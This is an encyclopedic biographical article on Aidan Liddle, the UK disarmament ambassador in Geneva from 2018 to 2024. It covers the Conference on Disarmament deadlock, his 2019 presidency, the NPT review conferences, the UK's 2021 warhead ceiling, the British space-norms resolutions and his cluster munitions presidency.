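# Aidan Liddle: British diplomat and UK Ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, 2018 to 2024

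## His career and the Geneva post

Aidan Liddle is a British diplomat who headed the UK's delegation to the Conference on Disarmament (CD) in Geneva from July 2018 to July 2024. The CD is a body of 65 states set up to negotiate disarmament treaties. It takes decisions by consensus, so any participating state can block a proposal. Liddle's title as head of delegation was Permanent Representative, and he had the personal rank of ambassador. His work extended well beyond the CD and covered nuclear, biological and conventional weapons, security in outer space, and the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). These are weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action, though states have long disputed the exact definition.

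Most of the public record of this work comes from the UK government, which employed Liddle and on whose behalf he spoke. Readers therefore have to judge whether a given sentence expresses his own opinion, the UK's position, or, as is often the case, both.

### Career before Geneva

Liddle is from Newcastle-upon-Tyne and read Classics at Hertford College, Oxford. He then worked as desk officer for the Nordic countries at the UK government agency that tries to attract foreign investment to Britain. In 2003 he joined the Foreign and Commonwealth Office, now the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO). His official biography, *Aidan Liddle*, lists his later posts but dates very few of them.

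Liddle was attaché for consumer affairs at the UK's mission to the European Union in Brussels when Britain held the EU presidency in 2005. The presiding country chairs most of the meetings where member states negotiate EU law, so its attachés usually have to help run the talks as well as argue their own country's case.

From there he went to Islamabad as Head of Press and Public Affairs at the British High Commission, as Britain calls its embassies in Commonwealth countries. He was there by August 2006, the month in which the Sun Journal places Pakistan's arrest of Rashid Rauf, a British-Pakistani dual national suspected of involvement in a plot to bomb airliners over the Atlantic. Reuters that month quoted a High Commission spokesman, "Aiden Liddle", on Britain's request for Rauf's extradition. Liddle was still there in January 2008, when five British police officers arrived to help investigate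 the assassination of Benazir Bhutto, the former prime minister. In Rediff's *British sleuths scour site of Bhutto killing* (2008), he described the team as part of the Pakistani inquiry, with no independent role, and said its help would be mainly forensic.

The Rauf request and the Bhutto investigation were both delicate matters, and Liddle limited his comments on them. He said the Rauf request related to a British murder inquiry dating from 2002, while the Home Office would not discuss any link to the bomb plot. He made clear that Pakistan was in charge of the Bhutto investigation, at a time when her party wanted a UN investigation and had already rejected a British one.

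Liddle then held three jobs in London: Private Secretary to the Permanent Under-Secretary (the most senior official in the Foreign Office), Head of the Southern Africa Section, and Deputy Head of the EU Internal Department. The biography doesn't date these jobs, but it lists his postings in reverse chronological order from Stockholm to Brussels, which places the London years between Islamabad and Stockholm. If the London jobs are also in reverse order, he was Private Secretary first.

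In Stockholm he was Deputy Head of Mission, second to the ambassador. According to another government biography, *Peter Ruskin*, Ruskin took up that job in 2018. This is consistent with Liddle leaving for Geneva that year, but does not prove that Ruskin directly succeeded him.

None of the jobs on the list was in arms control. Liddle came to the subject as a generalist with experience of European negotiation and speaking to the press, and he first wrote about it as a newcomer. Liddle (2018), in *Disarmament in Geneva*, reported that he had arrived at the end of July to take up the post. He published those first impressions on 11 October, after one CD session. His account and the official biography, which also gives July 2018, rule out 2019 as the date of his appointment. The UK took its four-week turn chairing the CD in 2019.

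### What the post involves

*David Riley OBE*, the official page for Liddle's successor, describes the Permanent Representative as the UK's foremost diplomat at the CD. The post is a specialist one within the UK Mission in Geneva. Another ambassador oversees the whole mission and deals with more than 35 organisations, including the World Health Organization, the World Trade Organization and the CD itself, as the government explained in *Change of UK Ambassador and Permanent Representative to the UN*.

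Ministers and the FCDO in London set policy. The ambassador explains it to other governments, negotiates within its limits, and reports back on what those governments will accept. Rowland (2013), an earlier holder of the post, told the other delegations in his first speech to the CD that a change of ambassador did not signal any change in UK policy.

Liddle set out his priorities in October 2018. Besides the CD, he named strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention, the debate on how to respond to new technologies such as LAWS, and British help for the treaties on conventional weapons. He gave as examples the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention and the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional arms. He also mentioned the review cycle of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear-weapon states and commits its parties to non-proliferation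 and disarmament, but left it for a later post. He did not list outer space, though he was writing about it by the following June, or chemical weapons, which are banned by a treaty with its own organisation in The Hague.

### The CD and the consensus rule

The CD began work in 1979, succeeding smaller negotiating committees that dated back to 1962. It sits for 24 weeks a year. The presidency rotates alphabetically among members every four weeks, so six countries chair each session and a state waits about eleven years between turns. A president has only four weeks to bring 65 governments to agreement and cannot override an objection.

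Under the consensus rule, a decision passes only if no participating state objects, so a state can let a proposal pass by staying silent. The rule covers procedure as well as substance. Before the CD can start negotiating, it must agree by consensus on a programme of work that sets out what it will negotiate and how. A government that dislikes the idea of a particular treaty can therefore stop the talks from opening and never have to reject a finished text.

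In his first post Liddle conceded that the CD was not negotiating treaties, its main task, and could not even agree on a programme of work. He took some encouragement from 2018, when members set up five subsidiary bodies to discuss particular subjects and adopted reports from four of them by consensus. Although these were reports and not treaties, he wrote that this was "beyond most people's expectations". He also observed that consensus can be hard to reach even on texts with no legal force. Many governments see their basic security at stake, while others regard nuclear disarmament as the most urgent problem in the world and have built part of their political identity on it.

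Liddle defended the Conference on historical grounds. He argued that disarmament goes through long periods of deadlock and occasional openings, such as the late 1960s and early 1970s or the years after the Cold War. In his view, negotiators cannot produce an opening, but they can do technical work and test one another's positions so that talks move quickly when one comes.

He added that no other forum brings together all the states that possess nuclear weapons, the allies that rely on their protection, the regional powers and the advocates of disarmament. He made a similar case to a group of British parliamentarians. *The United Kingdom's Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Diplomacy*, an account of the meeting by the nuclear policy think tank BASIC, describes the CD as the only disarmament negotiating body that includes states outside the NPT. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined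 the treaty, are all members of the CD.

This is a serious argument for nuclear weapons, because a treaty has limited effect if some of the countries that have the weapons stay out. It is weaker for other weapons. Governments negotiated both the Mine Ban Convention and the Arms Trade Treaty outside the CD, and Liddle had listed both among his priorities. But the United States, Russia and China have stayed out of the Mine Ban Convention, which is the sort of gap he had in mind when he wrote of measures "that bind everyone". His account is weakest on the deadlock. He treated it almost as something beyond anyone's control that diplomats must wait out, although governments lodge the objections and diplomats deliver them.

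### The First Committee and the separate treaties

Each autumn, much of the Geneva disarmament community goes to New York for the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security. Many countries send their Geneva diplomats because those diplomats cover these subjects for the rest of the year. Liddle first attended in 2018, alongside colleagues who had been to a dozen or more sessions, and described the four weeks in the FCDO's *Disarmament Blog*.

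The committee works in two phases. States first give their views on the agenda, which took more than 70 hours over 24 meetings in 2018. They then vote on draft resolutions and decisions, of which there were 68 that year. Between meetings, sponsors negotiate over the wording to win more votes. All 193 UN members take part, each with one vote and the same speaking time.

The First Committee decides by vote, so a determined minority cannot block its decisions. In 2018 Russia and the United States put forward rival proposals for work on how states should behave in cyberspace, and the committee approved both, which left the UN with two separate processes on one subject. Under the CD's consensus rule, either country could have blocked the other's proposal. First Committee resolutions are not legally binding, but Liddle credited them with "some political weight". They can also start something new,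 as in 2018, when one approved a 2019 conference on a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East.

Treaties already in force have their own meetings, with their own membership and rules. Liddle compared them to machinery that needs constant maintenance, because states have to carry out what they agreed, keep the rules up to date with technology, and pay for the staff. For example, Liddle (2019) wrote that the UK would sit on the committee that judges bids for money from the Arms Trade Treaty's voluntary trust fund.

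It can also be slow. A reader commenting on his first post asked about a Chinese proposal for an international code of ethics for biologists. Liddle replied that experts had discussed it at a Biological Weapons Convention meeting in August 2018 and marked it for further work. But the treaty's parties had hardly engaged with the experts' work at their annual meeting in December, he said, and the next real chance to discuss the proposal would come the following August. The Review Conference, where the parties periodically assess how the treaty is working and set further work, would follow in 2021.

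The UK's disarmament team also covers the talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW's protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A CCW working group, the Group of Governmental Experts, has handled LAWS since 2017.

### Personal and official statements

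The record of what Liddle said and did consists of signed blog posts, speeches the government published under his name, and UN documents. His author page on the Foreign Office blog site shows nine posts between October 2018 and June 2019, and later posts until at least August 2022.

The blog posts come closest to a personal voice. Liddle (2019), in *Disarmament blog*, quoted his old history teacher on the way history "often rhymes". But the posts appeared on a government site, and they move between "I" and "the UK". In January 2019 he wrote that he was "convinced" of the value of multilateral disarmament, and in the next sentence he promised that the UK would remain at the forefront of it. This was British policy, and he may well have believed it too, but the text alone doesn't show whether he did. His reply about the code of ethics, in a comment thread, also gave the British position and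 used the plural throughout. He wrote that "we" found the idea interesting, and that "we" thought scientists should lead on it instead of having governments impose it.

Liddle's judgements about his work are better evidence of his own views. He found the First Committee more political than Geneva, and he wrote that critics of the Conference on Disarmament had missed the point. Neither remark commits the government to anything, and he could have left out either one if he disagreed with it.

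Liddle had less room to speak for himself in speeches, which he gave on behalf of the UK. He began the UK's closing statement in August 2022, *Tenth Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference*, with Jorge Luis Borges's advice not to speak unless one can improve on the silence, though the joke may have been his own choice. In *UK statement on Ukraine*, in March 2022, he condemned Russia's invasion before the Conference on Disarmament. He referred back to what Lord Ahmad, a Foreign Office minister, had told the same body that Monday, and followed the line the minister had set.

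Staff also share the work. *Disarmament and Arms Control Attaché*, a vacancy notice on jobup.ch for a post in the disarmament team, lists drafting and delivering statements among the duties. Liddle also had a deputy, Simon Cleobury. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's profile, *Mr Simon Cleobury*, says he was deputy disarmament ambassador from 2017 to 2023 and represented the UK at the CD and in other Geneva forums. When a UN document attributes a remark or a paper only to the United Kingdom, it is evidence of the British position during Liddle's time, and he was probably involved, but it is not evidence that the words were his.

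### Succession

David Riley succeeded him in July 2024. Riley had joined the Foreign Office in 2000 and, unlike Liddle, had already served at the UK's missions to the UN in both Geneva and New York. In their appointment statements, six years apart, both men said they were "excited" to join the mission in Geneva and looked forward to "playing my part". The similarity suggests that first-person statements on government web pages reveal little about the people quoted. No reliable source names a post that Liddle has held since.

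## The Conference on Disarmament and nuclear diplomacy

### The case for a deadlocked Conference

In July 2020, when the Conference on Disarmament met again after a 122-day pandemic break, Liddle again argued for patience with it and asked on his blog whether anyone had missed it.

This time Liddle began with the case against the CD. He wrote that it had launched no new negotiation since it finished work on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and that governments had negotiated later treaties elsewhere, including those on cluster munitions and the prohibition of nuclear weapons.

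Liddle's main evidence for patience was the nuclear test ban. Experts in Geneva spent the 1970s and 1980s working out how to verify a ban, when a treaty looked unlikely. Once the politics changed, the CD completed the formal negotiations within two years. He also argued that the consensus rule reassures nuclear-armed states that nobody can override their basic security interests. If governments scrapped the CD today, he argued, they would be unlikely to agree on a better body.

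The test ban is a weaker example than he suggested. India refused to accept the finished text in the CD, so the treaty's supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote. It has still not entered into force.

Meyer (2021), a former Canadian disarmament ambassador, blamed the CD's paralysis in *Does the Conference on Disarmament have a future?* on an "extreme version" of the consensus rule and on members who put national preferences ahead of compromise. Meyer called the result a "diplomatic charade" and wanted to move the CD's main subjects to other forums. Arms Control Today's *CD Fails to Adopt Program of Work* (2019) reported that the CD had agreed on a programme of work only twice since 1996.

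The two men largely agree on the facts but disagree about whether nuclear-armed states would negotiate outside the Conference. The evidence favours Liddle on this point, because those states boycotted the 2017 talks on the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. His case for using the quiet years is weaker, because it depends heavily on one treaty from the 1990s and on members being willing to hold technical discussions.

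Other diplomats still make his argument. Associated Press of Pakistan's *International security environment deteriorated markedly* (2026) quotes the CD's president, from Pakistan, comparing the conference to a bus that is not to blame when its passengers cannot agree on a destination. Pakistan itself has long blocked talks on a treaty to ban the production of fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in nuclear weapons.

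### The 2019 presidency

Liddle chaired the Conference in February 2019, when the UK took the presidency for the first time since 2008. Ukraine, the previous president, had failed to get agreement on a programme of work. Liddle judged that members were still unlikely to reach consensus on which negotiations to start, so he decided to try for structured discussions instead.

His plan built on the subsidiary bodies of 2018. UN Geneva's *Conference on Disarmament Holds First Plenary* (2019) reports that he proposed four such bodies, on nuclear disarmament, fissile material, an arms race in outer space, and negative security assurances, which are promises not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none. Each would hold ten meetings, up from seven the year before. He also proposed two special coordinators, one to study how new technologies affected the CD's agenda and one to consult on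 its working methods and membership.

Most of the first reactions were polite or favourable, but there were early signs of the later trouble. Cuba said it would have liked the plan better if it knew who the coordinators would be. Iran wanted a negotiating mandate for every core subject. Liddle circulated a draft decision on 21 February and a second revision on 11 March. The next day, according to UN Geneva (2019), he stressed that the decision was procedural and obliged delegations only to keep talking.

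That was true, though the draft also pointed towards treaties. The mandates set out in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Conference on Disarmament fails to re-establish subsidiary bodies* (2019) required all four bodies to consider "options for negotiations".

Liddle put the draft to the CD on 14 March, at the last plenary of his presidency, with several oral amendments that he called technical. Syria and Venezuela said the changes were substantive and that they needed to consult their capitals, so he suspended the meeting until the afternoon. UN Geneva's *Conference on Disarmament Holds Last Plenary* (2019) reports that Russia then objected that the amendments added a reference to a legally binding instrument, Cuba complained that the text existed only in English, and Turkey said it was too early to decide. The United States answered that a core group had no interest in moving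 the Conference forward, however much time it was given. The CD reached no consensus and did not set up the subsidiary bodies or appoint the coordinators.

In a post dated 22 March, Liddle named six countries that had refused to endorse the proposal: Russia, Cuba, Syria, Venezuela, Iran and Turkey. At the meeting he had counted at least seven. He wrote that some of them feared the coordinator for working methods and membership could be used to "politicise" the CD. By his account, Russia would return to work only on its own terms. It wanted outer space and the use of chemical and biological weapons by terrorists to rank alongside nuclear disarmament, and no other delegation supported this. He concluded that the CD had lost the momentum of 2018, and that a third of the session had passed without a plan for detailed discussions.

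This was the chairman's account of his own defeat, and the meeting summary is more favorable to the objectors. Russia asked for subsidiary bodies like those of 2018, plus a separate one for the remaining agenda items. The CD had set up such a fifth body in 2018, but the British draft left it out. Venezuela complained that some of the proposed coordinators came from governments publicly opposed to it. Even South Africa, which Liddle did not list among the blockers, thought the request for more time was justified and was reluctant to "sign a blank check" on working methods.

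Cuba said it was still ready to accept subsidiary bodies, so simply repeating the 2018 arrangement might have had a better chance. But the United States had welcomed the idea of coordinators on membership and working methods, and dropping them could have lost support on the other side.

By September, Liddle found it hard to feel anything but disappointed with the year, but he praised a Dutch paper on how the programme of work had grown from a simple planning tool into a document that tries to settle mandates in advance. He saw this change as the reason the CD kept failing to adopt a programme.

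The CD eventually returned to the model he had proposed and had subsidiary bodies again by March 2022. *Annual Reports to the General Assembly*, a list kept by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, includes subsidiary body reports that the CD adopted in 2024, the year he left. The CD still had not opened a treaty negotiation.

### Meetings of the five nuclear-weapon states

Liddle also worked in a much smaller group, the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the UK and the United States. Diplomats call them the P5 because they are also the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Britain convened their first conference on NPT matters in 2009. The talks are mostly private. BASIC's *Can the P5 process deliver on disarmament?*, written before an earlier meeting in Beijing, warned that the secrecy made the five look like a "cosy club".

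The five nuclear-weapon states met in Beijing again at the end of January 2019, for their first annual conference since 2016. Foreign and defence ministry officials attended, along with disarmament diplomats from Geneva. They discussed the three parts of the NPT (disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful use of nuclear technology) and compared their nuclear doctrines, meaning how and when each might use its weapons. Liddle wrote that understanding one another's doctrines helps avoid miscalculation, and that poor relations made the meetings more important.

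A reader asked why Britain was doing nothing to save the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which Washington and Moscow had given up a whole class of land-based missiles. Liddle replied that the UK was not a party to the treaty, that Russia was in breach of it, and that only Russia could save it, by complying.

Britain took over as coordinator of the five in May 2019. In October, Liddle reported to the First Committee on behalf of all five governments, including Russia's (*UN General Assembly, 74th Session*). He listed their work on doctrines, a nuclear-weapon-free zone in South-East Asia, a glossary of nuclear terms, peaceful uses and the technical side of a fissile material treaty. In the UK's much harsher national statement to the same debate, Liddle held Russia responsible for the collapse of the INF Treaty and accused it of secretly developing missiles that could reach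 European cities with little warning (*UN General Assembly 74th session*, 2019).

The next conference took place at Lancaster House in London in February 2020. Thomas Drew, a senior Foreign Office official, chaired it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Powers Discuss Arms Control*. The first day included a session with almost 80 people from outside government, which Liddle presented as a contribution to transparency. The five agreed to hold joint events on doctrines and peaceful uses at the coming NPT Review Conference, to publish a second part of the glossary and to present national reports. They also agreed to continue discussing doctrines and ways to reduce nuclear risks after the conference.

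None of this involved giving up warheads. Such meetings are valuable because they help prevent a war that starts by mistake, but this benefit is hard to demonstrate, and non-nuclear states had also been promised disarmament. The contacts continued after the invasion of Ukraine. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *P5 Conferences* (2026) reproduces a Chinese statement that experts from all five countries discussed doctrines in Dubai in December 2024.

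### The 2021 warhead ceiling

On 16 March 2021 the British government published its Integrated Review of security, defence, development and foreign policy, which raised the ceiling on the UK's nuclear stockpile from 225 warheads to 260. The government had previously intended to cut the ceiling to 180 by the mid-2020s.

Three days later, in *The Integrated Review and Disarmament*, Liddle (2021) described the decision as a rise of about 15%, made necessary by a changing security environment. He emphasised that 260 was "a ceiling, not a target" and was not the size of the actual stockpile, and he called the changes "fully compatible" with Britain's obligations under the NPT. The rise was about 15% when measured from 225, but 44% when measured from the 180 that Britain had promised.

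He also reported that the government would no longer set public ceilings for its operational and deployed weapons, and that it had "slightly enlarged" the circumstances in which it might review its promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the NPT.

John Gower, who had worked on nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence, thought this last change was arguably the most significant. In BASIC's *Hubris, Hypocrisy or Hedge?*, he noted that Britain now reserved the right to review the promise because of emerging technologies as well as chemical and biological weapons. He also argued that secrecy about deployed warheads would force adversaries to assume the worst. Gower accepted that Liddle's facts were correct, but he expected most NPT members to see the review as a step backwards and thought Liddle's job had become "significantly more challenging".

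Disarmament groups went further. One campaign statement, *Integrated Review reverses decades of progress on disarmament*, said the increase directly contravened Britain's commitments under the NPT. Salisbury CND's *ICAN and the Integrated Review of Defence and Foreign Policy* (2021), posted the day before the review came out, said an increase would disregard most of the world's states, which wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons through the new treaty prohibiting them.

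The legal charge is hard to prove. The NPT sets no limit on warheads, and its disarmament article obliges members to pursue negotiations in good faith. The groups have a better case on the political promises made at Review Conferences. In 2010 the five nuclear-weapon states undertook to make further efforts to reduce their arsenals, and a higher ceiling is hard to reconcile with that. Liddle asserted in his post that the two were compatible, without explaining why. He also did not indicate whether he thought the decision wise, and an ambassador explaining a three-day-old government policy could hardly have criticised it.

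### Ukraine and the 2022 Review Conference

On 3 March 2022, a week after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Liddle told the CD that it could not stay silent when one member invaded another. He accused Russian forces of bombarding residential areas and called on Russia to withdraw. He also rejected the Russian foreign minister's claim, made to the CD two days earlier, that Ukraine was seeking nuclear weapons. Ukraine had joined the NPT in 1994 and sent the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia. In return, Russia, Britain and the United States gave it assurances in the Budapest Memorandum against the threat or use of force.

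Liddle then turned to disarmament. He accepted that the invasion would affect how other countries judged their own security, but argued that it made arms control more important. He wanted states to strengthen existing treaties and call out violations, and the nuclear powers to reduce the risk of misreading one another. He reminded them that only two months earlier the five had adopted a joint statement on avoiding nuclear war. He also called for immediate negotiations on a fissile material treaty, which could not begin without Russia's consent.

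The same difficulty arose that August at the NPT's tenth Review Conference, which also works by consensus. The pandemic had delayed it since 2020, most recently a week before delegates were due to travel for a January 2022 opening. The parties spent four weeks in New York negotiating a final document on disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful use of nuclear energy, but Russia blocked it. Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

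In his closing statement, Liddle said that "one delegation" had prevented agreement on a text that Britain was ready to support. He suggested that Russia was never likely to accept a document that exposed, even obliquely, the consequences of its war. He said that promises made at the 1995, 2000 and 2010 conferences remained valid. He also listed work that could go ahead without a final document, including a project with Norway on how to make disarmament irreversible and a working group, agreed that evening, on improving the treaty's review process.

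He took the near-agreement as evidence that more united the parties than divided them. That was a generous reading, since he acknowledged in the same speech that many delegations were disappointed by what the text left out. Some of those ready to accept it were therefore settling for less than they wanted. Like Russia, the United States has also blocked a final document. It did so in 2015, in a dispute over a proposed conference on the Middle East, and Britain and Canada sided with it.

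A year later the parties began preparing for the next Review Conference. In his August 2023 statement, *First Preparatory Committee for 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference*, Liddle told them that gradual disarmament, negotiated multilaterally through the NPT, was the only credible route to a world without nuclear weapons. He said that reducing the risk of nuclear war was urgent but no substitute for disarmament. He also urged Russia to return to full compliance with New START, its arms treaty with the United States.

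Liddle said Britain would concentrate on verification, irreversibility and transparency. He regretted that the new working group had failed to agree on proposals for better reporting by the nuclear-weapon states. He defended Britain's own record by saying it had roughly halved its stockpile since the Cold War. He did not mention the ceiling of 260 warheads, or that Britain had stopped publishing figures for those it had deployed.

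The 2026 conference ended in May without an agreed document, after a dispute between the United States and Iran over Iran's nuclear programme. It was the third conference in a row to end without one. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) gives 2031 as the date of the next conference.

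## Two British-led efforts: space security and cluster munitions

Outer space has been on the agenda of the Conference on Disarmament since 1982, but its members have never opened treaty negotiations on it. In 2020 Britain took the subject to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. A year later Liddle began a one-year term as president of the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

### Behaviour instead of objects

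The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans weapons of mass destruction in orbit, but it does not ban conventional weapons there or missiles that can hit a satellite from the ground. Russia and China want to fill the gap with a new treaty, known as the PPWT, which would prohibit placing weapons in space and using or threatening force against objects there. They proposed a draft in the CD in 2008 and updated it in 2014.

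Such a treaty has to distinguish weapons from ordinary satellites, which is difficult. A satellite built to approach and repair another could also disable it, and any satellite can do serious damage if its operator steers it into another. Banning everything that could do harm would outlaw useful equipment, while banning only satellites intended as weapons would make legality depend on their owners' intentions. A reply to readers under Liddle's August 2020 post, apparently his own, added that governments would be very reluctant to let inspectors examine satellites before launch. Their capabilities are even harder to check in orbit.

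Britain proposed that states agree on responsible behaviour instead. They might agree, for example, not to create debris deliberately or not to approach another country's satellite without warning. Observers on Earth can track what a satellite does even when they cannot tell what it is for. In a December 2020 question-and-answer session, published as the Space Court Foundation's *Reducing Space Threats*, Liddle said that this approach "largely bypasses" the problem of verification.

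That is true of movements in orbit, but jamming and cyberattacks are harder to observe and trace. Rules on behaviour would also let a country build and deploy a weapon as long as it did not misuse it. One reader of Liddle's post remarked sarcastically that the last thing anyone wanted was to "propose any actual arms control".

The UK government (2020) overstated its case at the launch when it argued that existing proposals did nothing to prevent attacks from Earth on satellites. The Russian and Chinese draft would forbid such attacks, though it would not ban the ground-based missiles that could carry them out.

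Liddle probably did not invent the approach. In June 2019 he wrote that a UN research institute's conference had greatly improved his grasp of space security. Liddle (2022) recalled in *Disarmament* that more than 30 countries joined a statement at the First Committee in autumn 2019 that suggested focusing on behaviour. He presented the draft resolution to other governments in Geneva on 26 August 2020, but the UK sponsored it, and he gave his team much of the credit for getting it through.

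### Resolutions 75/36 and 76/231

The General Assembly adopted the British text as resolution 75/36 on 7 December 2020, by 164 votes to 12 with 6 abstentions. It asked governments to study threats to space systems and to describe which actions they considered responsible, irresponsible or threatening. They were to send their views to the UN Secretary-General, who would write a report with recommendations for further work. The resolution contained no rules, and Liddle said there was as yet "nothing to comply with" when asked about deadlines for compliance.

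Russia opposed the draft most persistently. By Liddle's account, it asked the First Committee to declare itself not competent to consider the draft, arguing that the subject was the peaceful use of space and belonged to another committee. The First Committee rejected the motion by a wide margin.

Jessica West, a researcher at the Canadian peace institute Project Ploughshares, summarised the other objections at the same event. Some governments found terms such as "responsible behaviour" subjective, and some wanted only a treaty. The first complaint has some force, because a majority could label its rivals' conduct irresponsible and overlook its own. Liddle replied to the second that the resolution did not exclude other initiatives, and that many supporters of the Russian and Chinese draft had voted for the resolution.

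West also reported complaints that the draft does not define a weapon in space or the use of force and has no verification measures. Liddle said only that Britain opposed it "for reasons that are well known". The Indian space policy specialist Rajagopalan (2020) welcomed the British proposal as an alternative because it let governments identify threats from their own point of view.

The Secretary-General's report was ready for the First Committee's session in October 2021. Britain then proposed a second resolution, which would set up a working group open to all UN members. The First Committee approved it by 163 votes to 8, with 9 abstentions. According to the UN meeting summary, the opponents were China, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia, Syria and Venezuela. India, Israel and Pakistan were among those abstaining.

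Support had grown since the committee's first vote, when 150 states were in favour, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *国連における「責任ある行動の規範、規則及び原則を通じた宇宙における脅威の低減」決議案* (2020). But Britain had not won over Russia or China, and any useful rule would have to cover their satellites. Russia wanted the text to focus on preventing an arms race rather than on space security broadly, as Payload's *UN Committee Votes “Yes” on Space Norms Resolution* reported. The General Assembly adopted the text on 24 December as resolution 76/231.

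### The working group and its successor

The group held its first substantive session in Geneva from 9 May 2022, under Hellmut Lagos of Chile. The subject that week was existing law. Experts gave briefings in the mornings, and governments discussed them in the afternoons. Liddle reported broad agreement that the UN Charter and international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in armed conflict, apply in space. He also noted that governments interpreted some concepts differently.

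The second session dealt with threats. The third considered possible norms, or shared expectations of conduct, and how they might contribute to a binding treaty, according to Project Ploughshares' *The Open-Ended Working Group on Reducing Space Threats*. The process therefore still included discussion of a treaty, although Britain had designed it to get around the dispute over one.

The group finished its fourth and last session in early September 2023 without an agreed report because Russia would not join a consensus. A few days later, Liddle recorded The Arms Control Poseur's podcast *Rules and norms for outer-space behaviour with Aidan Liddle*, in which he still pointed to the lack of "rules of the road" in space.

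Two rival tracks followed, one on space threats and one on practical measures to prevent an arms race, a subject on which China and its partners sponsor their own resolutions. In December 2024, after Liddle had left Geneva, the General Assembly replaced them with a single working group, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 GA1Uni Study Guide* (2025), a guide for student simulations of the UN. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists two sessions a year for the group from 2025 to 2028. The group's mandate is to address the prevention of an arms race in space "in all its aspects", so it covers both behaviour and weapons.

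Project Ploughshares' *Open in Name Only* describes how the new group's first session, in April 2025, returned to old disputes. West saw cautious progress in July, but also silence on key threats and limits on civil society participation. At the third session, in July 2026, the Philippines spoke about showing due regard for other users of space, exercising restraint in activities that might cause interference, and protecting services that civilians rely on, according to its space agency, PhilSA. These are the kinds of rules Britain had wanted governments to discuss.

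Britain has meanwhile asked for less in New York. Its 2025 UN General Assembly text, *Reducing space threats through norms, rules and principles of responsible behaviours* (2025), only put the subject on the agenda for 2026, and even that went to a recorded vote. In October 2026 the First Committee again approved two resolutions that China co-sponsors, on practical measures and on not being the first to place weapons in space. *外交部：愿推动外空探索成果惠及全人类* (曹, 2026) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman repeating the call for a negotiated legal instrument. Six years after Britain launched its initiative, governments have agreed to discuss behaviour and weapons together, but the new group has yet to produce rules on either.

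### The cluster munitions presidency

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters many small bombs over a wide area. Some fail to explode and can kill people years later. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, in force since 2010, prohibits its members from using, producing, stockpiling or transferring these weapons. It also requires them to clear contaminated land within ten years, though they can ask for more time.

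Liddle had expected Britain to take over the presidency early in 2021, but the pandemic delayed the treaty's Second Review Conference until September. That conference confirmed him as president of the Tenth Meeting of States Parties, and his term began on 22 September 2021. As president, he had to speak for all the members as well as for Britain.

Liddle set out three priorities on his first day. He wanted more countries to join the treaty, and planned to use British diplomatic and military contacts in the Commonwealth and South-East Asia to find out what was stopping them. He also wanted new sources of money for clearance, because development budgets could not cover the need. One option was an impact bond, in which investors pay for the work in advance and a donor repays them if it achieves agreed results. His third priority was to hold a meeting between the annual ones, design a process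 for recruiting the head of the treaty's small support unit, and make its finances more secure.

### Cuts to British mine clearance funding

About two weeks later, newspapers reported that Britain planned to cut its own spending on mine clearance. MAG, a British charity that clears mines, said funding would fall from nearly £125 million over three years to £25 million over the next three, a cut of 80%. Iraq, Lebanon, Myanmar, South Sudan, Vietnam and Zimbabwe would receive nothing. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United Kingdom* cites press estimates of a cut of at least 75% from about £100 million. It also shows that annual spending had fallen from £56 million in 2019 to £25 million in 2020.

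MAG complained that the countries losing money were the ones the presidency had made diplomatic priorities. This was at least partly right. Vietnam and Myanmar belong to the South-East Asian group that Liddle had singled out. Support for Cambodia, where he had planned a workshop on new kinds of finance, was also due to fall sharply.

Lord McDonald, the Foreign Office's most senior official until 2020, raised the contradiction in the House of Lords that November. He said Britain appeared to be "failing to put our money where our mouth is" (Parallel Parliament, 2021). The minister, Lord Goldsmith, conceded that funding had fallen and said the government was reviewing the decisions.

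In June 2022 the government announced up to £100 million for the next phase of its clearance programme, according to the FCDO's *UK calls for the end of cluster munitions use around the world*. The first two phases each lasted four years. If the next phase also lasted four years, the full £100 million would come to £25 million a year, well above the level planned after the cut but less than half of what Britain spent in 2019.

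Nothing suggests that Liddle had a say in the cuts, and his next blog post, in January 2022, did not mention them. The cuts still weakened his position, since he was asking others to find new money while his own government planned to withdraw some of its own. The charities did not hold this against his team, and the HALO Trust (2022), which also clears mines, thanked the presidency in Geneva and London for the way it had worked with them.

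### The Tenth Meeting of States Parties

In May 2022 Liddle chaired the treaty's first meeting between annual sessions since 2015. The meeting was largely technical, but he wrote that the use of cluster munitions in Ukraine overshadowed the discussions. Britain had condemned that use in March on behalf of the treaty's members.

The Tenth Meeting took place in Geneva from 30 August to 2 September 2022. Liddle presided and handed over to Iraq's ambassador at the end, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Tenth Meeting of States Parties*. The convention's *10MSP highlights* reports that 426 delegates attended, including representatives of 74 member states and 14 states outside the treaty.

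Most of the work was routine. Members gave Bosnia and Herzegovina, Chad and Chile more time to clear their land, and Guinea-Bissau declared that it had no cluster munitions. The presidency gave a brief update on new forms of finance and presented a draft procedure for choosing future heads of the support unit. Membership was 110, the same as in 2020, so Liddle's campaign had not yet brought in new members.

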